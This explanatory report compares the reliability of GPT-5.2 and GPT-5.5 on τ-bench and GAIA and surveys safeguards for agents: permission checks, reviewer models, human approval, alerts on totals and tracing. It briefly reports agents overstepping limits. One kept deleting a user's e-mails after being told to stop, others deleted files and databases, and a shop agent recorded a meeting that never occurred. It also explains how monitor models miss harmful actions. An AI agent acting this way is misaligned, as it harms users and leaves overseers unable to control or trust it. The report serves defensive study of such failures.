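The scores below show what changed between two generations of one product. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The τ-bench scores come from Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, and the GAIA scores come from Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA. The GPT-5.2 scores are for the plain version. The Princeton group tested GPT-5.2 with additional reasoning separately.

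| | GPT-5.2, τ-bench | GPT-5.5, τ-bench | GPT-5.2, GAIA | GPT-5.5, GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% | 33.2% | 62.8% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Types of action | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Order of actions | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Resource consistency | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Tool faults | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Changed formats | 0.89 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
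| Reworded instructions | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| Calibration | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Confidence separation | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Brier score | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Compliance | 0.95 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Harm severity (1 = no harm) | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Overall reliability (without safety) | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.79 |

**Consistency** has barely improved. On GAIA, accuracy nearly doubled while outcome consistency rose only from 0.58 to 0.60. Both models choose similar types of action from run to run but vary the order, as Rabanser and colleagues found across the models they tested.

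The τ-bench accuracy and compliance figures are all multiples of 1/78, which fits three runs on each of 26 tasks, not the five runs per task that the paper describes. If so, the accuracy and outcome consistency scores imply that GPT-5.5 succeeded in every run on 18 or 19 tasks, in some runs on five, and in no runs on two or three. By the same calculation, GPT-5.2 succeeded in every run on 12 or 13 tasks, in some runs on six, and in no runs on seven or eight.

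These counts also give the repeated-success rate, the share of tasks on which a model succeeds in all three runs. GPT-5.5 succeeded in about 80 per cent of single runs, but its repeated-success rate was 69 to 73 per cent. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 60 per cent of single runs, and its repeated-success rate was 46 to 50 per cent. The rise in outcome consistency from 0.79 to 0.83 amounts to one task, too little to establish any improvement.

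So few runs also make an agent look more consistent than it is, because a few runs often agree by chance. If an agent's success on every task were a coin toss, its outcome consistency should be 0, but it would score 0.33 on average with three runs and 0.20 with five. A score of 0.60 from so few runs therefore overstates the agent's consistency.

The group's preprint used a faulty formula for outcome consistency, as four readers pointed out. The formula gave every task with mixed results a score of zero, so an agent that succeeded four times out of five scored no better than one that succeeded three times. *New Paper*, an essay for general readers by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, reported a range of 30 to 75 per cent, which dates from before the correction. With the new formula, the 15 agents score between 0.55 and 0.87, averaged over both benchmarks.

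An agent that nearly always fails can score high on outcome consistency. Four agents share the top score of 0.84 on GAIA. Three of them answer between 68 and 79 per cent of the questions correctly, but the fourth, Claude 3 Haiku from 2024, answers only 12.9 per cent correctly. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models are often as consistent as larger ones or more so, and suggest that large models vary more because they have more ways to approach a task. Part of the effect is arithmetic, however, because an agent with average accuracy $a$ cannot have an outcome consistency below $(2a-1)^2$. That minimum is 0.55 for Claude 3 Haiku on GAIA and 0.07 for GPT-5.5. The metric is thus less independent of accuracy than Rabanser and colleagues claim.

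**Predictability** results are mixed. Calibration has clearly improved, and the group found the best results among Anthropic's recent models. On τ-bench, GPT-5.5's stated confidence differed from its actual success rate by 11 percentage points on average, compared with 27 for GPT-5.2. Confidence separation has improved less steadily, rising between the two models on τ-bench but falling slightly on GAIA. The most accurate agent on the dashboard, at 80.0 per cent, has an average separation of 0.54, so its confidence is almost no help in identifying which runs failed.

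GPT-5.5 has a Brier score of 0.84 on τ-bench. An operator who ignored the agent's stated confidence and predicted an 80 per cent chance of success for every run would have scored about the same, because a constant guess equal to the agent's accuracy $a$ scores $1-a(1-a)$. GPT-5.5 did somewhat better than a constant guess on GAIA, with 0.80 against 0.77, while GPT-5.2 did worse than one on τ-bench. Much of the apparent progress in predictability on τ-bench comes from higher accuracy, since a model that succeeds more often is right more often when it states high confidence.

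The PREreview comment objects to relying on an agent's statements about itself, because the wording of the question can change the answer. Rabanser and colleagues reply, in effect, that operators have few alternatives. Providers of the leading models do not usually give access to the models' internal probabilities, and using a separate judge adds expense and delay.

**Robustness** was close to 1 for most agents when tools failed or formats changed, though the faults may have been too mild to be a good test. Rewording the question lowered it more. On GAIA, nine of the 15 agents lost more than 15 per cent of their accuracy when the same question was written in the style of a hurried user. Even the agent with the highest overall reliability on that benchmark lost nearly a quarter. The paper calls it counterintuitive that the models handle technical failures well but do worse when a question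 is rephrased.

Part of these losses may be noise. The formula caps the score at 1, so a chance drop in accuracy between two sets of runs lowers the score, but a chance rise can't lift it above 1. Still, chance alone is unlikely to explain a loss of a quarter on 165 questions. On τ-bench, rewording had little effect on most recent models, and GPT-5.5 lost nothing. The group's explanation is that a customer-service agent has only a few valid tool calls to choose from, so a slight misreading does limited harm, whereas on the open web it can lead the agent to run a completely different search.

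**Safety** has improved most compared with the oldest models. On τ-bench, GPT-4o, acting as judge, found a violation in 64 per cent of cases for Claude 3 Haiku, according to Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, and in about 6 per cent for GPT-5.5. The most common violation across all models is a wrong amount of money, such as a refund larger than what the customer paid. GPT-5.5 was no safer than GPT-5.2. Assuming 78 runs, GPT-5.5 had five with violations and GPT-5.2 had four. The average severity of these violations was between medium and high. All these figures depend on GPT-4o's judgements, and nobody has established how reliable those are, as PREreview's comment rightly notes.

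Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of fast progress in capability have brought only small gains in reliability. The evidence supports them on consistency but is less clear on the overall score. Princeton writes on its dashboard that GPT-5.5 is no more reliable than its predecessors on GAIA, but its overall score there is 0.79, compared with 0.72 for the plain GPT-5.2. Nearly all of that difference comes from robustness, especially to tool faults, which GPT-5.2 had handled unusually badly. Princeton's statement may refer to the version of GPT-5.2 with more reasoning.

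The two benchmarks also cover only a small sample of what agents do, and the group used only one scaffold for each. Operators often change the scaffold to make an agent more dependable, as Anthropic did with the checking procedure in its office shop. The dashboard's newest models are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, and it has no scores for Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6, the models involved in the file and database deletions of July 2026.

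### Will better models make the problem disappear?

Rabanser and colleagues hold that even capable agents need a separate measurement of reliability unless their accuracy is perfect. An agent that never fails is perfectly consistent, and it can state full confidence every time without being wrong. Current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and researchers keep setting harder ones. As long as agents make mistakes, two with equal accuracy can differ as much as agents A and B.

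The τ-bench counts support the objection more strongly than this reply implies. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, the number of tasks that the agent solved every time rose from 12 or 13 to 18 or 19. Most people would call that a large gain in reliability, and it came with a more capable model. Outcome consistency barely changes, because a task that the agent used to fail every time and now solves every time scores 1 in both cases. In this small sample, the number of tasks with mixed results fell only from six to five, and those are the tasks that an operator cannot hand to staff in advance.

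In their essay, Rabanser and colleagues also consider whether accuracy could become high enough for the remaining failures not to matter. They put the threshold for unsupervised, high-stakes work between 99.9 and 99.999 per cent, and doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach it. They concede that a linear extrapolation of their own results would reach full reliability in about three years. But they don't expect progress to stay linear, because they think going from 99 to 99.9 per cent will be about as hard as going from 90 to 99. They acknowledge that this is a judgement rather than a finding.

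Such thresholds are also hard to verify. To be 95 per cent sure that an agent fails less than once in a thousand runs, a tester needs about 3,000 runs without a failure, and for less than once in a hundred thousand, about 300,000. A benchmark with 26 tasks is far too small for this, so an operator who needs such a figure would have to measure it in operation or limit the damage a failure can cause.

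The time horizons published by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, show how much shorter tasks must be for a model to succeed more often. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs for the task. Its 80 per cent horizon is shorter, by an amount that depends on how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For a hypothetical model whose odds of success halve whenever task length doubles, a 50 per cent horizon of four hours would mean an 80 per cent horizon of one hour and a 99 per cent horizon of about two and a half minutes.

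Someone who reads only the 50 per cent figure could therefore badly overestimate what an operator can delegate. But the 80 per cent horizon does not measure consistency, because it averages over many tasks of similar length. A model may reach it by always solving the same four-fifths of them, like agent A, or by having an 80 per cent chance of solving each one, like agent B.

### When consistency is not wanted

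The other objection is that some metrics measure things an operator may not want. A program for collecting ideas would be useless if it produced the same list every time. An agent that always follows the same sequence of steps may be easier to audit but worse at getting around unexpected obstacles. Training a model to be consistent may also stop it from finding better methods. Rabanser and colleagues reply that operators can change the weights or leave a metric out, and that a profile of scores is meaningful only for a particular use.

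That answer works for the separate metrics but weakens the overall score, since two operators who weight the metrics differently could rank the same agents differently. At a refund desk, identical claims should get the same outcome, but the order in which the agent looks up the purchase and the policy usually doesn't matter. The order does matter if one of the steps is a check that has to come before the payment.

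The reliability an operator needs also depends on who acts on the agent's output. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent with 90 per cent accuracy and unpredictable failures can be a useful assistant to a programmer who reads every suggestion, yet unacceptable where its output takes effect directly. They propose that operators set minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent moves from testing into service, and repeat the tests when the model, the tools or the data change. In their essay they advise operators to build these tests from their own cases. A shop, for example, would submit the same refund requests many times, in the words its customers use, and count how many requests get the right answer every time.

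## Limits, automatic checks and human approval before an action takes effect

An operator who cannot be sure that an agent will decide correctly can check its decisions before they take effect. A proposed refund, for example, may have to pass four checks. The agent needs permission to use the refund tool. Fixed rules compare the refund with the shop's records, for instance to see whether the amount exceeds what the customer paid. A second language model may review whether the refund fits the request and the policy, and a person may have to approve it. Few agents have all four checks. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven programming agents, found some with almost no safety controls and others with several layers.

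### How companies keep unreliable agents in service

In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) asked developers how they make agents dependable enough for real use. They interviewed 20 teams for 30 to 90 minutes each and checked the findings with a 47-question online survey. From 306 valid responses, they kept the 86 that described a system in service or in a pilot. Reliability was the main obstacle. Asked for their top development priority, 38 per cent of respondents chose core technical performance, which covers reliability, robustness and scalability. Another 17 per cent chose compliance, and 3 per cent chose governance.

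Most teams restricted the agent, and few tried to improve the model. One agent that investigates server faults has read-only access, so it writes a bug report and an engineer decides what to change. Other teams let the agent write only in a sandbox, then apply rule-based checks before its work reaches the live system. Some give it a wrapper API, which hides the production system behind a small set of simplified commands, or the same access rights as the employee using it. Many start with their own staff, because a mistake there does less harm and an expert is close by. Staff are the main users of 52 per cent of the surveyed systems. In the survey, 68 per cent of agents take at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47 per cent take fewer than five.

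These answers are self-reports from teams that got an agent into service. The study has no comparison group of failed projects, so it cannot show that the restrictions caused the teams' success. Respondents came largely from the researchers' professional networks, and many skipped questions (60 answered the one about steps). The data date from April to November 2025, and vendors have since built products for agents that run for hours unattended. The restrictions still make sense for an operator who cannot measure a failure rate of one in a thousand, because a read-only agent can't issue a wrong refund even if it misreads the order.

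### Permissions, fixed rules and written instructions

A permission check is based on who is calling, which tool they are calling and which data the call touches, not on the reason for the call. It can stop a refund agent from deleting customer records, but if the agent is allowed to issue refunds, the check won't stop it from issuing a wrong one. The check also helps only if the operator knows which permissions he has granted, which the founder of PocketOS did not.

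Fixed rules check the contents of the agent's call. A shop can cap the amount of a single refund, refuse any refund larger than the original payment, and require the login system rather than the agent to confirm the customer's identity. An environment check compares the target of a command with a list of live systems. A rule that the scratch database must not have the same address as the live one would have saved the developer's website in July 2026. These rules cost almost nothing to run and always give the same result for the same call.

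Rules fail in cases their author did not foresee. A cap of 50 dollars per discount would have allowed nearly every bad sale in Anthropic's office shop, though a cap on the weekly total of discounts might have caught them. Rules also block correct actions. If a shop gives refunds only after items are returned, it will refuse to refund a recalled item that customers are told not to send back. Some checks also require judgment that no rule can replace, such as whether a photograph shows real damage.

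Many operators write such limits into the agent's instructions instead. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". It began deleting messages from her real inbox and continued after she told it to stop. Like the written rules at PocketOS, an instruction can only influence what the model generates, whereas a limit enforced in code checks the call afterwards. If an agent obeys its refund cap in 99.9 per cent of cases, a shop with 10,000 refunds a day will still have about ten that break it. Putting the cap in the payment tool prevents all of these, if the programmers wrote the check correctly.

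Instructions remain useful for things that code can't express, such as how to treat a customer whose story is unclear, but a limit that code can express belongs in the tool. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reaches this conclusion for the Advanced Photon Source, an American X-ray laboratory where a wrong command can damage an instrument. The paper tells developers not to rely on the agent for physical safety. The tools should check each value against operating limits and accept only approved classes of command, at a limited rate, while the human operator can override the agent at any moment.

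They also recommend giving the agent fewer and larger tools. An agent that needs a picture should call one function with the location and step size instead of moving the motors, opening the shutter and reading the detector separately. Similarly, if the refund desk's tool took only an order number and worked out the amount from the payment record, the agent could no longer get the amount wrong.

### A second model as reviewer

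Some actions need judgement to approve but come up too often for a person to review each one, so a reviewer model can decide whether they may go ahead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one such system, for the company's programming agent. Actions that change nothing, such as reading a file, skip the review, and so do edits inside the project, which the user can reverse. A separate model reviews everything else. It first gives a quick yes or no, leaning towards blocking. If it blocks the action, it considers the same material again and reasons before it decides.

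The quick pass alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5 per cent of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees. Adding the second look cut this to 0.4 per cent, but raised the share of harmful actions that got through from 6.6 to 17 per cent. Anthropic measured that share on only 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, so the true rate with the second look could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent.

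In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, a user had asked the agent to tidy up a proposed code change, and the reviewer took this as permission to overwrite the shared history of the code. Anthropic gives the reviewer the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but leaves out the agent's explanations and the results of the calls, because adding them made the reviewer worse at catching such actions. As a result, the reviewer cannot tell whether the agent looked up a job number or made it up. This would be a serious gap at a refund desk, because the return status of order 4821 appears only in the result of a call. A shop would have to supply the reviewer with such facts directly from its database.

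Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, tested how well reviewers judge whether an operation is authorised. They wrote fifty scenarios, each placing one operation, such as a refund, in four situations. In two of the situations somebody had validly authorised the operation, and in the other two the authorisation was missing, withdrawn or too narrow. A reviewer that always blocks the operation, or always allows it, therefore gets half of the cases wrong. On 160 test cases, two of the eight reviewers made no mistakes, while another let through 58 of the 80 forbidden operations.

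Some apparent successes had nothing to do with the model's judgement. When Jing and colleagues asked a small model to give a structured explanation with each decision, all 80 forbidden operations were blocked. But in 58 of those cases, the software blocked the operation because it could not read the model's answer. The same fault also blocked permitted operations, and only ten of 80 went through. After the researchers forced the output into a fixed format, 71 permitted operations went through and all the forbidden ones were still blocked. An operator who counted only blocked forbidden operations would have rated the two versions equally.

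Adding another reviewer can also do more harm than good. On a second set of 1,215 access requests, the best model wrongly approved one and wrongly refused ten. Requiring a second model's approval as well prevented the one wrong approval, but the second model rejected 171 legitimate requests. The second model had made no mistakes on the 160 test cases, so a perfect score on one kind of case does not reliably predict performance on another.

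A reviewer that reads only the text of a command may also miss its effect. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which deletes old build files and rebuilds the program. A file in the project determines what the command deletes, and in a badly written project that may include the source code. The paper's system, Caper, saves the state of the workspace and then runs the command in a sandbox without network access. The reviewer gets a short report of what changed. If the reviewer approves, the changes stay. Otherwise, Caper restores the saved state.

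The researchers tested this on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command destroys a file, each paired with a harmless version that uses the same command. Without the report, the reviewer blocked 62 per cent of the harmless versions, and 18 per cent of the dangerous tasks ended in damage. With the report, those figures fell to 1 and 8 per cent. In one task, a database migration also dropped three tables. The report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, so the reviewer blocked the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the migration.

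This would probably have helped the developer who lost his website's database, if the sandbox had held a copy. It helps much less with payments and e-mails, because their effects leave the sandbox and cannot be rolled back. Wu and colleagues cut off network access for that reason. A shop could rehearse a refund only with a dummy payment service, which would check the amount and the recipient but not whether the customer deserves the money.

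### What developers report about misses and false alarms

OpenAI has a similar reviewer for its programming agent Codex. The feature's documentation, *Auto-review*, describes it as changing who reviews the agent's requests without giving the agent new permissions. The agent works in a sandbox, and only requests to go beyond it need a decision. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the proportions with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After the refusals, the agent found a safer way in four cases and asked the user in three.

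Anthropic's system did far worse in an outside test. According to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, researchers from Hong Kong and Zurich built 128 scenarios for tasks such as cancelling a job or cleaning up old files, many with deliberately vague requests. A Claude model judged which of the agent's 253 actions had gone too far, and humans checked its judgments.

| Test | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
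|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, real sessions of its employees | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Trębacz and colleagues, artificial cases and real requests | 9.7% | 0.9% |
| Vague requests, according to besthub.dev | 81% of 142 | 19.8% of 111 |

The results probably differ mostly because the test cases differ. When a user asks an agent to cancel "my job" and three jobs are running, neither the agent nor the reviewer can know which one she means, and even the correct verdict is open to argument. The 81 per cent is therefore good evidence that vague requests are dangerous, but weak evidence of what happens on an average working day. The two developers tested their own products, and OpenAI's harmful cases were artificial. OpenAI estimated false alarms as the share of requests that the reviewer refused although a user had approved them, and some of those users may have been wrong.

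### Why most warnings can be false

Even a good reviewer produces mostly false alarms when harmful actions are rare. Suppose an agent performs 10,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful, and a reviewer catches 90 per cent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest. It flags 9 of the 10 harmful actions and about 200 of the 9,990 harmless ones. Of some 209 flags, only 9 are real, or about 4 per cent. In general, if $h$ of $n$ reviewed actions are harmful, and the reviewer flags a share $c$ of the harmful and a share $f$ of the harmless ones, then

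$$\text{share of flags that are real} = \frac{h\,c}{h\,c + (n-h)\,f}$$

Now suppose the shop reviews only the 500 actions a day that it cannot undo, and that all 10 harmful ones are among them. The reviewer still catches 9, but wrongly flags only about 10 of the 490 harmless ones, or 2 per cent. Of the roughly 19 flags, 9 are correct, or 48 per cent. An employee who spends a minute on each flag needs about 19 minutes a day instead of three and a half hours.

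This estimate may be too favourable because it makes two assumptions. First, it assumes that all ten harmful actions are among the 500. If three of them were instead reversible changes, such as a wrong note in a customer's file, nobody would review them, and the reviewer would catch about six of the ten. Second, it assumes that the false-alarm rate stays at 2 per cent. The rate may rise, because a payment looks riskier than a database look-up. At 10 per cent, about 58 flags would contain 9 real cases, or 16 per cent, which is still several times the share a reviewer would find by checking everything.

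The false-alarm rate matters more here than the catch rate. At the rates Anthropic reports (83 per cent caught, 0.4 per cent false alarms), the full 10,000 actions would produce about 48 flags, 8 of them real cases. The shop would miss one more harmful action every day or two but have 160 fewer flags to review. OpenAI made the same choice for a model that reviews program code, accepting somewhat more missed defects because users bypass a check that raises too many false alarms. For a tool that pays out large sums, an operator might reasonably choose to catch more harmful actions and pay for the extra staff to review the flags.

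### The person who approves

A human approver can know things that no system has recorded, such as what the customer said on the phone that morning. In practice, approvers usually say yes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of individual permission requests but reject 39 per cent of the plans that the agent presents before it starts. The 97 per cent alone does not prove carelessness, because even a perfect approver would approve 99 requests in 100 if 99 were harmless.

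Anthropic also tested attention more directly in an experiment. A research firm hired 1,053 professional testers for what they thought was a programming study, and in each session it replaced one permission request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it, while the automatic reviewer blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5 per cent after fifty or more requests, as one would expect if approval becomes routine.

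The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a real user, and Anthropic sells the product that performed better. Its evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, serious harm that the user had not asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with automatic review. But users chose the mode themselves, and they may approve by hand precisely when the work is risky. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This advice is consistent with the experiment, because examining one important change is different from clicking through the fifty-first request.

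People did much better in Yan's study, where 113 participants from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant for a day of e-mail, travel and shopping. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 60 per cent of these. They had only 18 requests to review, more than a third of which deserved refusal, and each was in plain language and stated the amount or the recipient, whereas in Anthropic's experiment a single bad command came up among many ordinary ones.

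A second group had help from a model, which let eight actions through and referred ten to the participant. It referred all seven of the excessive ones, so it missed nothing, and the participants then approved 46 per cent of them. A correct warning is thus worth only as much as the decision that follows it. (Not every approval was a mistake, since some people may have been glad of a 12-dollar travel insurance.)

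The third group wrote standing rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 81 per cent of the rules. When the assistant asked, they approved 67 per cent of the excessive actions. Fatigue from the number of requests can't explain this, because they saw about 11 requests each, while the first group saw 18. Perhaps setting the rules made them feel safer. The study can't establish this, and Yan assigned later recruits only to this group. It does suggest that setting most rules to "ask" postpones decisions to a moment when the operator may take less care over them.

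Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. How closely practitioners looked at a request depended on their trust in the agent, the importance of the task, time pressure and the possible consequences. The researchers warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the approvals may reflect fatigue. Many tools do this by offering a button that stops further approval requests. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval, and many of these rules covered every program in a language such as Python.

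Such shortcuts turn up in accounts of real damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and traced 105 of them partly to the user's review. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request showed a command without its effect on the files. Because the study covers only reports of damage, it can't show how often automatic approval goes well. Operators can fix the problem in the 31 cases by having requests show what the action will do. For example, a refund request that shows only `issue_refund` and a number is easy to approve out of habit, so adding the amount, the item, the return status and the fact that the shop cannot take the money back gives the approver something to check.

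### Referring doubtful cases and watching the totals

An operator can direct human review to cases in which the agent or the reviewer is unsure. Two of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed have a model score its confidence in each answer. An expert checks the answers with low scores and a random sample of the rest. The sample is essential because mistakes made with high confidence are not otherwise referred to the expert. If a shop pays 1,000 refunds a day without referral and 2 per cent of them are wrong, an employee who checks 50 at random will find about one error a day.

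How much referral helps depends on whether the model is less confident when it is wrong, and the calibration results above give little reason to assume that it is. Yan measured the effect in a separate test of a model that sorts tools by their consequences, such as spending or deleting. When a user had forbidden a category, the model's errors let through 14 per cent of the tools in that category. Sending low-confidence cases to the user cut this to 11 per cent, but raised the share of harmless tools that were held up from 4 to 7 per cent. Only three of 120 tools fell below the confidence threshold, so the model made most of its errors with high confidence.

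Repeated blocks are another reason to call a person. Anthropic's system stops the agent after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in one session and hands the decision back to the user. If no user is present, it ends the run. The agent may have misunderstood the task, or the reviewer may be blocking correct actions because it lacks a fact that the user can supply.

All these checks judge one action at a time, but some faults are visible only in the totals. Trębacz and colleagues track how often the agent asks to leave its sandbox, how often the reviewer refuses, and how often users overrule the reviewer. A shop can track refunds, denials and tool errors in the same way. Suppose the shop handles 2,000 requests a day and normally pays a refund on 6 per cent of them, or 120. If the requests are independent, the daily number of refunds has a standard deviation of about 11, so an alert set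 three standard deviations above normal would trigger at around 152. An agent that began to pay 60 undeserved refunds a day would trigger it on the first day, but one that paid 20 usually wouldn't.

An alert on totals comes after the first bad refunds have been paid, so it can only limit how many follow. It cannot identify the bad ones, and the rise may have an innocent cause, such as a product recall or the week after Christmas. It also will not go off if the agent has made the same mistake since its first day, because the mistake is then part of the normal rate. A rise in tool errors can give an earlier warning, since an agent that cannot read the return status may start to guess. But the base-rate problem recurs if the shop watches too many rates at once. With fifty checked every hour, chance alone would produce one or two false alarms a day.

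## The records needed to reconstruct a decision

An alert on totals can show that refunds have risen, but finding out why one customer got no refund requires reconstructing her case. A good record lets an outsider, such as an auditor, do this without asking the people who built the agent. By the time a customer complains, those people may have left, the provider may have retired the model, and the shop may have rewritten its policy.

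### A refused refund on record

Suppose the customer with order 4821 asks for a refund while she still has the item, and the agent refuses. The hypothetical record below would let an auditor check that decision.

| Field | Entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Run and time | Run 7f3a, Monday 5 October 2026, 10:14:07 to 10:14:19 | Which decision is this? |
| Model | Requested `model-x`, answered by `model-x-0814` | Which model did the agent use? |
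| Scaffold | Release 3.8.2, temperature 0 | Which software and settings surrounded the model? |
| Instructions | Version 41, full copy | What had the shop told the agent to do? |
| Request | Full copy of the customer's message | What did she ask for? |
| Retrieved document | Returns policy of 1 September, full copy | Which rules did the model receive? |
| Tool call 1 | `get_order_details(4821)`. Result at 10:14:09: delivered 21 September, return "not shipped" | What did the database contain at that moment? |
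| Tool call 2 | `check_return_policy(4821)`. Result: item must be "received", return period ends 21 October | How did the rules apply to this order? |
| Tool calls 3 and 4 | `close_request(4821, "refused")` and `send_email`, with the full text. Both succeeded | What did the agent do, and what did it tell her? |
| Permissions | Read orders, close requests, send e-mail, refund up to 200 dollars | Could the agent have paid? |
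| Checks and approvals | No payment attempted, so no payment check. No person involved | Who or what else took part? |
| State before | Request open, no refund | What was the starting point? |
| State after | Request closed, no refund, one e-mail sent | What did the run change? |

An auditor can tell from this record that the return period was still open and the item had not come back, so the refusal was correct under the policy. If the parcel arrives on Tuesday and the database changes to "received", the time beside the first result shows that the lookup came before the change. If the second result had given a return period that ended in September, the auditor would look for the fault in the policy tool.

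The record needs both the model name in the request and the name of the version that produced the response, because a provider can direct a general name to whichever version is current. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, part of a widely used standard for monitoring software, has a separate field for each, with `gpt-4` as an example of the first and `gpt-4-0613` as an example of the second.

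It is easy to forget to record permissions, because they are usually stored in another system and change without notice. Crane and Railway still disagree about what kind of access tokens PocketOS could have had. A copy of the token's permissions, saved with the record of the deletion, would at least have shown what that token allowed.

The record of an approval should come from the system that granted it. Du and colleagues recommend logging every tool call, with its arguments and return value, in a searchable form. They add that an agent's plan, its memory of an approval or its statement that it has finished must not replace the record of authorisation or execution. An agent's own account can be wrong, as when Anthropic's shop agent recorded a meeting that never took place.

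### How software builds a trace

Monitoring software usually builds a trace from spans. A span is a timed entry for one operation. It has a start, an end, an identifier of its own and the identifier of the span that started it, known as its parent. All spans in a trace also share one trace identifier. With these, a program can draw the refused refund as a tree:

```
invoke_agent refund-desk                12.2 s
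├── retrieval returns-policy             0.2 s
├── chat model-x                         1.8 s
├── execute_tool get_order_details       0.3 s
├── chat model-x                         2.1 s
├── execute_tool check_return_policy     0.4 s
├── chat model-x                         5.9 s
├── execute_tool close_request           0.2 s
└── execute_tool send_email              0.6 s
```

The layout follows OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*, in which one span for the agent contains a span for each model call and each tool call. Ordinary web monitoring would record only the top line. Sentry's *AI agent observability*, a guide from a company that sells monitoring, gives the example of a request that standard tools recorded as succeeding in 4.2 seconds. In the third of five model calls, the model had picked the wrong tool. The tool returned outdated information, which the model then summarised accurately.

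A trace can also cover several services. When the agent calls the payment service, the scaffold sends the trace identifier and the current span's identifier in a format defined by the web standards body W3C. The payment service puts the same trace identifier on its own spans and names the agent's span as their parent, so both sets of entries form one tree. A trace can link agents in the same way. In Sentry's sample trace, a research agent hands its work to a writing agent through a tool call, and everything the writing agent does appears beneath that call. For work that lasts several days, a conversation identifier can connect separate runs for the same customer.

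The chain of records breaks at the first service that does not pass on the identifiers, and that service may well belong to an outside company. TechRadar's *Financial Services’ next AI risk is the workflow nobody can explain*, an opinion piece by a manager at the automation vendor UiPath, describes an insurance claim in which one agent compares the evidence with the policy and another recommends withholding payment. If the first agent misreads the policy, the second agent's trace will look faultless on its own. The insurer therefore needs the linked record even if a supplier runs one of the agents.

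### The unfinished OpenTelemetry conventions

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardises how software collects and exports such data. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts it, declared it ready for widespread production use in May 2026 (*Cloud Native Computing Foundation Announces OpenTelemetry's Graduation*, 2026). Its conventions for generative AI, which set the names and meanings of fields for models, agents and tools, are less mature.

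The project moved these conventions to a separate repository in June 2026. Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026), published by the vendor TrueFoundry, reports that they still had the status "Development" and that the new repository had no official release as of 21 August. Support also depends on somebody writing code to produce the spans for each agent framework. In November, OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) described writing this code as substantial engineering work and reported a test in which agents did much of it and engineers reviewed the results.

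Old records are harder to search when the standard for them keeps changing. Greptime (2026) lists changes in each version of the conventions from 1.37 to 1.41, including the renaming of the field `gen_ai.system` to `gen_ai.provider.name`. Existing software was supposed to keep its old format by default, so one company can easily collect records in both formats. An auditor who searches for only one field name will then miss part of the evidence. Recording the version of the conventions with each trace avoids most of this problem.

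The default settings are a bigger problem. Software that follows the conventions leaves out instructions, messages, tool arguments and tool results unless the operator chooses to record them. With the defaults, the record of the refused refund would contain little more than the tree above and some token counts. An auditor could see that the agent looked up the order, but not the fact he needs, which is that the result was "not shipped".

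OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* gives the size and sensitivity of the content as the reasons for the defaults. It recommends that production systems with large volumes or sensitive data store the content separately and include a reference to it in the trace. This is sensible advice, but the April 2026 version did not yet specify a common form for the references.

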